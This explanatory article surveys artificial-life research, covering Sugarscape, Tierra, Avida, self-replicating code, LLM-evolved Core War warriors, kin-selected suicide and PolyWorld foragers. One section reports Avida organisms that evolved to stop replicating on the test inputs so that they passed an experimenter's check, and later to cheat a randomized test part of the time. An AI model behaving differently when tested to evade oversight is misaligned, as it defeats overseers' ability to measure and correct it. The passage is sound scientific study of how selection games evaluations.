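*From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025) classes Sugarscape as a thought experiment, which works out the consequences of assumptions without modelling any particular society. Epstein called the general approach generative social science, in which researchers try to explain a social pattern by finding individual rules that produce it. In Sugarscape, scarcity and a few simple rules are enough to cause mass starvation, inequality and lasting conflict. This does not show that real societies develop these patterns for the same reasons, since other rules might produce them too.

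Simple rules can also produce behaviour that looks like planning. In one experiment, the northern and southern halves of the landscape alternate between wet and dry seasons, and sugar grows back slowly in the dry season. Kremer-Herman and Gupta found that agents with long vision migrate to the wet half, while agents with short vision and low metabolism stay put through the dry season. Epstein and Axtell called the second group hibernators. Agents with short vision and high metabolism search for leftovers and are the most likely to die. All three groups follow the same movement rule, and none anticipates the change of season.

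Epstein and Axtell wrote the agents' readiness to kill and their avoidance of retaliation into Sugarscape's combat rule, so the model is not evidence that aggression or caution emerges under survival pressure. Selection can change how far agents see and how much sugar they burn, but it cannot change the rule, because every agent has the same one. Peaceful agents could not appear even if they would leave more offspring. *Simulation of emergence in artificial societies* (2021) likewise builds in restraint, using a rule that depends on the population's Gini coefficient.

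Researchers can use fixed rules to test how a given amount of self-concern affects a population. In *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers*, Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2024) had agents score each move by its effects on themselves, weighted by a selfishness value s, and its effects on others, weighted by 1 − s. They tested 101 values of s, with 100 random starts for each. No populations died out when agents weighted themselves and others equally. But 62% died out when agents cared only about themselves, mostly through killing and competition for the richest land, and 67% died out when agents cared only about others, because they sacrificed themselves for small benefits to their neighbours.

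All the agents in each of these runs had the same value of s, so the results compare whole populations. They do not show which value would spread in a mixed population, where a selfish agent might do well by exploiting generous neighbours. *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents* (Kremer-Herman and Jiang, 2025) lets agents adjust their own greed to their circumstances, but by a method the researchers designed. Other researchers have replaced the fixed rules with language models, which bring in dispositions from human text. Testing whether selection itself can produce caution or aggression requires agents that inherit their behaviour, with mutations.

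## Self-replicating programs in Tierra and Avida

Some of the simplest agents that inherit their behaviour are computer programs that copy themselves. A program's offspring inherit the code that controls it, so a copying error can change how the offspring behave. These programs compete for processor time, which plays the role of energy, and for memory to hold their copies.

An early attempt, Steen Rasmussen's Core World of 1990, failed because the programs copied code into one another until none could replicate. The biologist Thomas Ray avoided this in Tierra by preventing programs from writing over each other's memory. In *Avida*, Ofria and Wilke call Tierra the first successful experiment of its kind.

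### Copying and dying in Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, in a memory with room for 60,000. The ancestor copies itself in four steps:

1. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts their positions to get its length.
2. It reserves a block of memory of that length.
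3. It runs its copying routine, which writes its instructions into the block one at a time.
4. It divides. The copy receives a processor of its own, and the parent starts on another copy.

The first copy takes 839 processor steps, and each later copy takes 813. Mutation occurs mainly at step 3, where Tierra flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. An 80-instruction program therefore makes an altered copy about once every 12 to 31 attempts. Tierra also flips bits at random throughout the memory, so every program would eventually break down even if nothing killed it.

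When the memory is about 80% full, which takes roughly 375 copies of the ancestor, a part of the system called the reaper starts killing programs. Newborns join the back of a queue, and the reaper removes the program at the front. A program moves forward when one of its instructions fails, and back when it completes either of two difficult instructions. Older programs usually die first, but those that make few errors last longer.

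### Parasites and resistant hosts

Ray designed the ancestor only to replicate. Its descendants included programs of several lengths that exploited one another or resisted exploitation.

| Type | Length in instructions | How it replicates |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Uses its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
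| New parasite | 51 | Persists alongside the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Makes parasites copy it instead of themselves |
| Social type | 61 | Replicates only next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and takes over their processors |

A single flipped bit can produce the first parasite. It changes the pattern in the middle of the ancestor that marks the copying routine into the pattern that marks the end. The mutant then measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lack the routine. Tierra prevents programs from overwriting their neighbours but lets them run their neighbours' code, so these offspring can use the copying routine of any host close enough to find.

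The parasite has little more than half as much code to copy as its hosts, which helps it outbreed them. But when hosts become scarce, its searches for a copying routine fail. Each failure moves it towards the front of the reaper's queue, and parasites die off until the hosts recover. Ray found that the two populations rise and fall in cycles, as predators and prey do in standard ecological models.

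The advantage of being short depended on how Ray allocated processor time. When every program received the same amount, short programs replicated sooner. When Ray made processor time proportional to length, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800. Two such populations died out soon after selection had lengthened their main types to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray suspected that programs of this length collected too many mutations to copy themselves accurately.

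### How Avida works

Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown began developing Avida in 1993 to give experimenters more control than Tierra allowed. Its world has a fixed number of cells, each with room for one organism. An organism reproduces by extending its memory, copying its instructions into the new part and splitting that part off as its offspring. The copy instruction sometimes writes a random instruction instead of the correct one, at a rate the experimenter sets.

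The offspring goes into a nearby cell and kills any organism already there, which by default is the only cause of death. The victim may be a random neighbour or the oldest one. Ofria and Wilke report that with random replacement, about half of all organisms die before they produce any offspring. Under either rule, an organism can't protect itself from a neighbour's offspring, so selection favours copying sooner over living longer.

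Organisms can also gain faster processors. Avida supplies them with numbers and rewards any that output the result of certain logical operations on these numbers. The higher speed takes effect only when the organism divides, and its offspring receives it too.

Researchers can record every mutation in Avida, repeat an experiment many times and change one condition at a time. In one study they evolved 100 populations for about 17,000 generations to see whether any would evolve a complex operation that tests whether two numbers are equal. Of the 50 populations rewarded for this operation and eight simpler ones, 23 evolved it. None of the 50 populations rewarded only for the complex operation did. The researchers then traced each successful lineage back to the mutation that first produced the operation. In three cases the mutation just before it had been harmful, cutting the replication rate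 by up to half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, the operation disappeared.

These methods can show which mutations and conditions a behaviour depends on, but not whether an organism values its own survival. In most Avida experiments, the organism's only input is numbers to compute with. These don't indicate when a neighbour is about to replace it, so it has no information from which to model its own death. Avida organisms can still evolve to kill themselves when this helps their relatives. Ofria and Wilke also caution that biologists can use digital organisms to learn how evolution works in general, but not to explain particular events in the history of life.

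### Survival of the flattest

An organism gains little from copying itself quickly if most of its offspring are not viable. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, illustrate this with two hypothetical types of organism. The fast type copies itself 1.5 times as quickly as the slow type, but only 10% of its mutated offspring are viable, compared with 20% for the slow type. All unmutated offspring are viable.

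| Share of offspring with a mutation | Viable offspring, fast type | Viable offspring, slow type |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 × 0.55 = 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.15 | 0.20 |

The figures are per unit of time, and the slow type wins once more than about 91% of offspring carry a mutation. Biologists picture the fast type on a high, narrow peak, where most mutations sharply reduce its replication rate, and the slow type on a lower, flatter one. Claus Wilke and colleagues therefore called the effect "survival of the flattest".

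In a 2001 test in Avida, researchers evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors for 1,000 generations, one at four times the mutation rate of the other, according to Caltech. They then chose the 12 pairs with the largest differences in replication speed. In each pair, the type that had evolved at the low rate replicated at least 50% faster than its counterpart, and in two pairs it was more than ten times as fast. When the two types competed directly, the faster one won all 12 contests at low mutation rates and lost all 12 at high ones. In one pair, the slower type gained the advantage above about 1.25 mutations per copy.

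The test used the largest differences in speed, which made it harder for the slow types and so strengthens the result. Wilke and Adami did not know exactly what made the slow programs robust, but suspected that their code had some redundancy and had lost highly optimised functions. As of 2003, virologists had no clear evidence of the same effect in viruses, many of which mutate at similarly high rates. In Avida, at least, selection can favour code that keeps descendants working even when it makes each program copy itself much more slowly.

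### The organisms that stopped copying when tested

Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which Avida organisms appeared to hide an ability from the experimenter. Ofria wanted to study robustness to mutation without the effects of faster replication. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

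Replication rates stayed level at first, as Ofria intended, and then began to rise. The test had always used the same input numbers, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they replicated faster than their ancestors.

Selection is enough to explain this, without any program needing to represent the test or want to survive it. Suppose a mutation makes a program stop whenever it reads the test's numbers. The program is no faster than its parent, so the system keeps it, and it replicates normally in the main population. If a descendant then gains a mutation that makes it 10% faster, the test cannot detect the improvement. After 50 generations, this faster line has grown by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, relative to the line it came from. A program with the same improvement but no stopping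 response fails the test and leaves no descendants. Because the system removes every improvement it can measure, only undetected improvements accumulate.

Ofria next used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the main population. This reduced the problem, but some organisms now performed the speed-raising operations only part of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved this by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main population and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

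The original response depended on particular numbers, so it did not transfer well to a new test. Selection also produced the different behaviour needed to evade the second test. Ofria and Wilke describe a similar loophole in Avida's rewards. When inputs were only 16 bits long, organisms evolved to guess answers at random, which often took less time than computing them. The developers lengthened the inputs to 32 bits.

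### Replicators that nobody wrote

Experimenters start Tierra and Avida with a program that can already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead started with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. In each round, or epoch, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and separated the halves. The instructions could copy bytes from one half to the other, but no fitness function rewarded copying. The number of programs never changed, so a program's code disappeared only when mutation or other code altered it.

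In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the population within 16,000 epochs. This happened in only 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 epochs, so replicators present by chance at the start could not explain most of the takeovers. About half the runs still had a takeover when the researchers switched off random mutation and fixed the order of pairings. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

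A later paper by some of the same researchers revises this conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that detects a replicator directly, before it spreads. The original system produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average, while completely random sampling needed 29 million. But random sampling needed only 94,000 when the researchers made useful instructions more common. Random mutation with the same bias also outperformed the original system when it changed one byte in 200 at a time. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is no better than well-tuned random search at finding a replicator, but is necessary for a replicator to take over.

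Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none arise from random code, although a hand-written one often took over. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to appear by chance.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) added a task to such a world. Programs that solved mathematical problems were more likely to be picked for interaction, but the system never copied them. Over a million epochs, replication and problem-solving evolved together. Programs that could not replicate disappeared, however well they solved the problems, because replicators overwrote them. Selection for persistence therefore began as soon as one program could copy itself, even though no one had designed it to persist.

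### Core War and Digital Red Queen

Core War, the 1984 programming game that inspired Rasmussen, puts rival programs called warriors into a shared memory, usually of 8,000 cells. A warrior can kill an opponent by placing an instruction in its path that stops it running. The last warrior running wins.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write warriors and suggest changes to them. They selected the warriors with the best scores under an explicit scoring rule, whether or not those warriors copied themselves. In a battle between N warriors, N points are spread evenly over time, and the warriors still alive at each step share that step's points. This rewards staying alive and killing opponents early. For example, if one of two warriors dies halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5.

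A single warrior that the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7% of human-written warriors on average. One specialist was then evolved against each of 294 human warriors. Of these human warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one specialist, but the average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9% of them.

In a second experiment, each new warrior had to defeat the winners of earlier rounds. Over successive rounds, the warriors became better at beating human-designed opponents they had never faced. Warriors from 96 separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, although their code did not. This convergence was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs.

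The most successful warriors ran many copies of their process at once, so an opponent had to stop every copy to win. This is self-preserving behaviour, but the score selected for it directly, and the language model had instructions to improve the warriors' performance.

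## Digital organisms that evolve to die for relatives

Selection in a survival world can favour agents that destroy themselves. In some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, some cells burst and release toxins called colicins, which kill unrelated bacteria nearby. The dead cell's relatives are usually resistant to the toxin, so they survive and face less competition. This is kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it helps relatives who carry the same genes. In Avida, the world of self-copying programs, researchers can test whether kin selection alone can produce organisms that kill themselves.

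### The suicide instruction

Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019), in *Suicidal selection*, let Avida organisms acquire a suicide instruction through mutation. Each time an organism runs the instruction, it has a 5% chance of dying and affecting the organisms up to two squares away, of which there are at most 24. Organisms count as kin if their programs differ from the dead one's in at most 3 of 100 instructions.

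The researchers tested two versions. In the first, an organism's death directly benefited nearby kin by making their offspring run five times as fast. In the second, it benefited kin indirectly by slowing the offspring of nearby non-kin to a fifth of normal speed. Control populations had an instruction that killed the organism but had no effect on its neighbours. Each set-up ran 30 times for about 2,000 generations, starting from an ancestor that could only copy itself.

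By the end, 12.52% of organisms attempted suicide when it directly benefited kin and 7.11% when it harmed non-kin, compared with 0.09% in the controls. Most attempts fail, so if each of these organisms tried once, roughly 0.6% of the population would die this way in the first case and 0.4% in the second.

The low success rate helps the instruction to spread. A gene that killed every carrier before it could reproduce would disappear in a generation. With a 5% chance of death, most carriers live, and many have a relative nearby whose death helps them reproduce faster. Early in the direct-benefit runs, one death reached about 20 kin on average. Hamilton's rule compares the future offspring that one organism loses with the faster reproduction of those 20 or so close relatives.

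This result is the strongest counterexample to the idea that selection for survival must produce self-preserving individuals. Self-sacrifice spread because it left more copies of the code that caused it.

However, Vostinar and colleagues wrote the suicide instruction and its effects themselves, and a single mutation could add the instruction to a program. The system also identified kin perfectly. The experiment shows that selection can spread and maintain self-destruction once it is available, but it does not show how likely a means of self-destruction is to arise from simpler parts.

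### How strictly to recognise kin

Vostinar and colleagues also varied how different two programs could be and still count as kin. The table shows the share of organisms that attempted suicide.

| Differences allowed between kin | Direct benefit to kin | Harm to non-kin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical programs only) | 7.58% | 7.33% |
| 3 | 10.32% | 7.11% |
| 100 (every organism counts) | 0.05% | 0.09% |

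The paper gives both 10.32% and 12.52% for what appears to be the same direct-benefit set-up, without explaining the difference. Both figures are far above those for the controls.

When every organism counts as kin, suicide disappears in both versions, but for different reasons. With a direct benefit, organisms that lack the suicide instruction receive the bonus but never die to provide it. Biologists call such organisms cheaters. With harm to non-kin, there are no non-kin to harm, so suicide has no benefit.

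When a death benefits kin directly, a definition of kin that is neither too strict nor too broad works best. Early in the runs, a death helped about 20 neighbours when kin could differ by up to three instructions, but only about 7 when they had to be identical, so a broader definition helps the behaviour get started. Later, it also lets cheaters, which lack the suicide instruction, benefit from the deaths of others. At one point, an average of 18 of the neighbours that counted as kin were cheaters when every organism qualified, compared with fewer than 5 when the limit was three differences.

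A stricter definition of kin exposes more competitors to harm, so harming non-kin involves no such compromise. Early in the runs, a death harmed about 14 neighbours when only identical programs were exempt, and 0.27 when the limit was three differences. Even so, the final rates of attempted suicide were almost the same. Vostinar and colleagues note that the strictest setting also penalises every new mutant, which leaves little variation in the population and so few non-kin to harm.

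### Dying at the right moment

A burst of toxin is wasted if only relatives are nearby. Many bacteria estimate how many of their own kind surround them by releasing a signalling protein and measuring its concentration, a process called quorum sensing. Johnson, Strauss and colleagues (2014) gave Avida organisms a similar ability in *More Bang For Your Buck*.

One new instruction measured the share of surrounding squares that held relatives and set a marker in the organism's memory if this share was below a threshold. A second instruction gave the organism a 5% chance of exploding, but only if the marker was set. An explosion killed every unrelated organism within two squares. The threshold could evolve, and organisms could use either instruction without the other.

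Both instructions spread. The threshold settled at about 92%, so organisms typically risked exploding only when at least 8% of the squares around them, or about two in 24, were empty or held non-relatives. Organisms with quorum sensing exploded less than half as often as organisms without it in a separate experiment. They also killed more competitors per explosion, about 2.0 compared with 1.2.

Johnson and colleagues then wrote one program of each type by hand and let them compete. The quorum-sensing type won all 30 contests when the two types started in equal numbers and all 30 when it started with 95% of the population, but it died out every time it started with 5%. Even a more efficient form of self-sacrifice may therefore fail to spread from a small minority, probably because the majority's explosions kill the unrelated newcomers.

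### Choosing whom to help

Experiments with less extreme sacrifices show more clearly what selection depends on when it favours helping relatives. In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) let Avida organisms donate energy to their neighbours. Each donation took 5 units from the giver and gave the recipient 50, and each organism could donate up to 100 times. The researchers made several rules for choosing recipients available and observed which ones spread over 50 runs.

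| Who receives donations | What happened |
|---|---|
| Any neighbour | Selection removed the behaviour |
| Parents and offspring | Organisms evolved to donate nearly 100 times each |
| Neighbours with programs more than 85% alike | Largely replaced donation to parents and offspring |
| Neighbours that donate at least once under the same rule | Lost to donation based on similarity |
| Neighbours that donate exactly as often under the same rule | Beat both family and similarity |

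The last two rules are versions of what biologists call a green beard, a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others with the same mark. A green beard should be the most accurate guide because it identifies the helping gene directly. It failed at first because one donation was enough to qualify for others' help, so an organism that donated twice was at a disadvantage. When Clune and colleagues raised the requirement to 25, 50 or 100 donations, organisms evolved to give about that many and hardly any more, and at 100 the green beard won.

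The final rule solved the problem by matching organisms that gave equally often. Under this rule, givers and recipients differed in an average of about 53 of their 100 instructions, compared with 14 for donations within families. Selection thus favoured generous help between barely related organisms if they shared the code for helping. Family membership matters in the other experiments because relatives are likely to share that code.

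### Hamilton's rule in foraging robots

In Avida, relatedness changes as a population evolves, which makes it hard to check whether helping appears exactly when Hamilton's rule predicts. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* solved this problem with simulated robots whose relatedness the researchers could set in advance.

Eight small wheeled robots pushed food items towards a white wall. A neural network with 33 evolving connection weights controlled each robot. Two of its outputs drove the wheels, and a third determined whether the robot kept the reward for a delivered item or shared it. Keeping the reward earned the robot c points, while sharing it earned the robot nothing and split b points equally among the other seven. Robots with more points were more likely to pass on their weights, so a robot that shared everything could reproduce only if its groupmates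 shared with it.

The researchers controlled relatedness by putting clones in the same group. For example, a group of seven clones and one unrelated robot has an average relatedness of 0.75. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and evolved 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations.

Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing will spread when relatedness, r, is greater than c/b. Suppose a kept item is worth 1 point and a shared one 4. At a relatedness of 0.75, sharing is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3 points, more than the 1 point from keeping, so it should spread. If a shared item is worth only 1.33 points and relatedness is 0.25, sharing is worth about 0.33 points and should disappear. In every case, the switch from keeping to sharing came where the rule predicted. When r equalled c/b, the robots shared about half their items on average,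 as they had at the start, but populations differed widely, as expected from chance when selection favours neither choice.

These predictions held even though the rule assumes that each mutation has a small effect. In the two set-ups the researchers examined, more than 40% of single mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. However, the scoring system made costs and benefits additive, so the experiment did not test the case where van Veelen expects the classical rule to fail.

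The robots could not recognise their kin or remember earlier encounters. Sharing evolved because the researchers placed clones together, so a robot that received food was likely to have the same weights as the one that shared it.

Biologists still disagree about the theory behind such predictions. Some have recently argued that inclusive fitness cannot explain extreme altruism in social insects and should be replaced by a measure called folk inclusive fitness. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) reply that these criticisms rest on misunderstandings and that folk inclusive fitness does not by itself predict the direction of selection.

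### Is death in single cells an adaptation?

Biologists have found genetically controlled cell death in many single-celled organisms, including bacteria, yeasts and algae. These deaths may have nothing to do with helping relatives, so the Avida results may not explain them. In *On the Paradigm of Altruistic Suicide in the Unicellular World*, Nedelcu, Driscoll and colleagues (2010) argue that some of these deaths are a harmful side effect of genes that otherwise help the cell survive.

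They mainly argue that a death can benefit others without having evolved for that reason. If stress triggers cell death, and damaged cells are more sensitive to stress, then the deaths will leave a healthier population even if selection never favoured them.

When researchers deleted a gene involved in cell death from yeast, the mutants survived conditions that killed normal cells. But they accumulated more mutations, could not regrow when moved to fresh food, and eventually lost in competition with normal yeast. The population may have suffered because damaged cells no longer removed themselves. However, Nedelcu and colleagues point out that the gene may also have other useful functions. The mutants contain more damaged proteins even when not under stress, so each cell may simply be less healthy.

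They also describe how such a harmful side effect could have arisen. The machinery for cell death may come from ancient parasites that killed their hosts. These may have included the ancestors of mitochondria, which now supply energy to complex cells. Cells came to depend on these former parasites, so they could not discard the killing machinery without losing something vital. Kin selection could later have adapted the same machinery to benefit relatives in species that live in groups.

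If cell death evolved to help kin, it should decay when it no longer helps them, but if it is a side effect of survival genes, it should persist. The Avida controls resemble this test, and suicide did not spread in them. But the suicide instruction in Avida has no other function, so an organism loses nothing by lacking it, whereas a yeast cell might lose a great deal by lacking the genes involved in cell death. Vostinar and colleagues therefore claim only that kin selection can be sufficient for suicide to evolve, and do not rule out other causes.

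Libby, Driscoll and Ratcliff (2018), in *Programmed cell death can increase the efficacy of microbial bet hedging*, propose another possible benefit. They model microbes of two types, A and B, where each disaster wipes out one type. Parents occasionally produce offspring of the other type, so a strain that keeps reproducing is more likely to have both types when disaster strikes. In a full habitat, however, no cell can reproduce until another dies, so a strain whose cells sometimes kill themselves makes room for new births.

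Suppose a disaster has left only A cells, including 10,000 from a strain with programmed death. In one round, 5% of that strain's cells die, and cells of the same strain fill 90% of the gaps. If 1% of births produce the other type, the strain's 450 births include 4.5 B cells on average. A rival strain without programmed death gets the other 50 births and has about a 60% chance of producing no B cells. If it produces none and the next disaster kills type A, the rival goes extinct.

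A strain with programmed death loses space when rivals fill the gaps left by its dead cells. If a fraction c of the strain dies each round, and its own cells fill a fraction q of the gaps, then after t rounds the strain has shrunk to (1 − c(1 − q))ᵗ of its original size. If 5% die each round, the strain shrinks by about 22% over ten rounds when its own cells fill half the gaps, but only about 5% when they fill nine in ten. In simulations of repeated disasters, the strain with programmed death won when switching between types occurred at an intermediate rate and fewer than about 10% of its cells died per round. Regular death in these simulations increases a lineage's chance of surviving without making any relative healthier.

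Some bacteria lose almost no chance to reproduce when they kill themselves. *The evolution of mass cell suicide in bacterial warfare* describes an experiment in which a DNA-damaging toxin from a rival strain caused 85% of *E. coli* cells to burst and release toxins of their own. Cells that could not burst died from the rival's toxin anyway. Like an agent that has finished breeding, a doomed cell would have had no more offspring, so selection can favor bursting even if it helps the cell's relatives only slightly.

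### Neighbours, benefits and cheats

Selection usually favours self-sacrifice only when relatives are close by. Johnson and colleagues report that in a 2004 study, Goings and colleagues found suicide most likely to evolve in Avida when organisms had a high probability of living among their kin, and less likely when the system scattered relatives at random. Nedelcu and colleagues caution that for most single-celled species, biologists do not know how closely related neighbours are at the distances that matter.

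The benefits also have to reach those relatives. When large blooms of microscopic algae collapse, the dying cells release nutrients that could feed their kin. Nedelcu and colleagues cite studies in which bacteria and other opportunistic species multiplied after such a collapse, which suggests that most of the nutrients went to unrelated organisms. Algae that live entirely by photosynthesis probably could not use them immediately. In Avida and the robot experiments, the rules delivered the benefits automatically.

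Finally, something has to limit cheating, and Clune and colleagues explain how this can happen when organisms help only close relatives. A mutant that gives less help than its relatives do receives more than it gives, so its descendants replace them. These descendants are then surrounded by other cheaters and receive little help, because more distant relatives no longer recognise them as kin. Neighbouring groups whose members still help one another can then replace the cheaters.

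Cheating can also reduce the cheater's own chance to reproduce. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, thousands of cells gather into a stalk topped with spores. The stalk cells die, and only the spores go on to reproduce. Nedelcu and colleagues cite a case in which mutants that avoided becoming stalk were later excluded from the spores, because the two processes are genetically linked.

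## Evolved neural foragers, from PolyWorld to worlds of 60,000 agents

Avida organisms cannot see a danger or move away from it. To study foraging, flight and attack, researchers evolve simulated animals that have senses, a body and a small neural network that controls them. Larry Yaeger, then at Apple Computer, described an early example, PolyWorld, in 1994. PolyWorld ran about 300 animals at a time, while some recent worlds hold more than 60,000.

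### How PolyWorld works

PolyWorld is a flat plain where food grows in random places. An organism's life there goes as follows:

1. A child receives a mixture of its two parents' genes, with some mutations. Each gene is a number from 0 to 255 that places a trait between two limits. If the limits for life span are 200 and 1,200 time steps, a gene value of 51 gives 200 + (51 ÷ 255) × 1,000 = 400 steps. Other genes set size, strength, top speed and the share of its energy that a parent gives to each child.
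2. Further genes describe the brain in outline. They set the number of groups of neurons, the size of each group and how densely the groups connect. For example, a density of 0.5 between groups of 8 and 10 neurons produces 40 connections. The program gives these connections random strengths and shows the brain random images before birth.
3. At each step, the program draws the world from the organism's point of view and feeds one row of coloured pixels into its brain, along with its energy level and a random number.
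4. Seven output neurons control eating, mating, fighting, moving forward, turning, the width of the field of view and the brightness of the organism's front. Every action uses energy, and so does the brain itself.
5. The brain adjusts its connections according to which neurons were active together.
6. The organism dies when its energy runs out or its life span ends, and its carcass becomes food.

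The learning in step 5 follows a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. The connection between two neurons changes by η × (a − 0.5) × (b − 0.5), where a and b are their activity levels, from 0 to 1, and η is a learning rate set by the genes. With η = 0.1, the connection between neurons at 0.9 and 0.8 strengthens by 0.012. If the second neuron is at 0.2 instead, the connection weakens by 0.012. PolyWorld has no rewards, for staying alive or anything else, though other researchers have let evolution set the rewards that agents learn from.

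When two organisms overlap, they produce a child if both try to mate, but they fight if either one tries to. The damage grows with the attacker's size, strength and energy, and with the activity of its fighting neuron. Large, strong organisms therefore make better predators, but they also use more energy. Each organism has two stores of energy, one for health and one for its value as food, and an attack drains only the first. A victim with 40 units of health and 70 of food value dies when it loses the 40, and its killer can still eat the 70.

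Many populations of random brains would die out before selection could improve them, so PolyWorld uses a temporary hand-written score until births keep pace with deaths. The score rewards eating, mating, moving, living a full life span and dying with energy to spare. When numbers fall too low, the program adds a random organism, crosses two of the highest scorers or, rarely, brings back the best organism so far. The score therefore selects directly for long life early in some runs. Other runs never needed it, and some never produced a population that could sustain itself. Yaeger describes behaviour only from the successful runs, so it is unclear how often survival pressure produces a viable forager.

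### What evolved

Four simple ways of life appeared in the early simulations.

| Yaeger's name | What the organisms did | Why it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Frenetic joggers | Ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate | In a world without edges or barriers, they ran into enough food and mates |
| Indolent cannibals | Stayed near their parents and offspring, and mated with, killed and ate one another | Mates were always close by |
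| Edge runners | Ran round and round the edge of the world | Dead runners left food on the route, and mates used the same route |
| Dervishes | Turned rapidly all the time | They stayed away from deadly edges but still met food and mates |

None of these strategies requires vision. The dervishes evolved in a world where any organism that crossed the edge died instantly, and their constant turning kept them from crossing it without having to detect it. This behaviour is self-preserving, but it would not protect them from a hole in the middle of the plain.

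Later simulations produced more varied responses. Some organisms sped up when they saw something, and some sped up or fought back when attacked. Others grazed, slowing down at each patch of food. In the most recent simulation that Yaeger described, organisms also sought out food, circled it while eating, and followed one another in small swarms.

Yaeger identified these behaviours by watching the organisms and had not analysed their brains, so what looks like fleeing may have a simpler cause. PolyWorld's organisms have no sense of pain. A victim can detect an attack only through a fall in its energy or through what it sees, such as the red colour of an organism that is trying to fight. An organism that speeds up whenever its energy drops would appear to flee an attacker, but it would also speed up when merely hungry. The observation shows that selection can produce a useful response to attack,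 but it does not show that the organisms have a concept of danger.

### The indolent cannibals

In early versions of PolyWorld, parents did not lose the energy their offspring started with. If a newborn starts with 40 units and killing it uses 10, a colony gains 30 units from each child it eats. Cannibals were most common under these rules.

Yaeger then made parents supply the newborn's energy. In the example, the colony now gives the child 40 units and gets back at most 40, so after the energy used to kill it, the colony loses at least 10. Cannibals became rare, appearing only occasionally in groups near the corners of the world, where organisms that steer badly tend to collect.

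Yaeger also tried removing all food from carcasses, and such colonies still appeared. He concluded that their main advantage was a ready supply of mates. The free energy from eating their families could still have helped the cannibals, as the earlier result suggests, without being essential to a colony.

The carcasses contained no food, so killing a neighbour only wasted energy and removed a possible mate. Yaeger does not explain why the killing continued. Perhaps a brain that tries to eat, mate and fight all the time is easier to evolve than one that does each only when it is useful. The joggers also tried to eat and mate constantly.

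The case is a warning about explaining aggression by hunger, even when the aggressor eats its victim.

### Sharing out the food

Foragers are in an ideal free distribution when none of them could eat more by moving. If one patch supplies 20 items of food per step and another 10, then 60 foragers should divide 40 to 20, so that each gets half an item. Griffith and Yaeger, in *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2006), repeatedly found a nearly ideal distribution in PolyWorld, although no setting in the program controls how organisms forage or cluster. Limited space and a maximum rate of eating may have caused the small departures from the ideal, which resembled those in models of human foraging.

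Yaeger and Sporns, in *Evolution of Neural Structure and Complexity in a Computational Ecology* (2006), found a similar match in ten runs with food in two bands of unequal size. The researchers gave the founders a hand-designed set of genes, so they tended to approach green, the colour of food, to turn away from red and attack it, and to mate with anything blue. The founders still could not sustain their numbers until evolution had improved them. The ten runs are therefore evidence that selection can refine an existing forager. Runs with random founders also produced viable populations, though after very different lengths of time, and are better evidence that selection can create a forager.

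### Does selection make brains more complex?

A longer history of survival pressure might be expected to produce more sophisticated agents. Yaeger and Sporns tested part of this idea with a measure of complexity that is high when neurons do different things but still depend on one another:

C = H(X) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all other neurons).

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe the activity. H(X) covers the whole brain, and each term in the sum is the entropy that remains in one neuron when the activity of the others is known. For three neurons that are each on half the time, C = 3 − 3 = 0 if they are independent. If they always match, C = 1 − 0 = 1. If two are independent and the third is on only when exactly one of them is on, C = 2 − 0 = 2.

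Over the ten runs, complexity rose by a modest but statistically significant amount. However, natural selection was again combined with a fitness ranking. Once a run reached its limit of 300 organisms, the program killed the least fit one whenever a new pair was ready to reproduce.

Random changes to a simple brain may make it more complex, so a rise in complexity also does not show that selection favours it. Later studies therefore compared PolyWorld runs with "passive" runs, where genes change without natural selection. Yaeger (2009) concluded that evolution always guides changes in complexity, but not always in the same direction. More complex brains went with better-adapted behaviour only when natural selection had produced the complexity, and not when random change or direct selection for complexity had produced it.

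Williams (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, compared worlds of different difficulty. Several properties of the brains, including how effectively they processed information, increased more with selection than without it, and more still in harder worlds. This fits the view that selection raises complexity only as far as survival requires.

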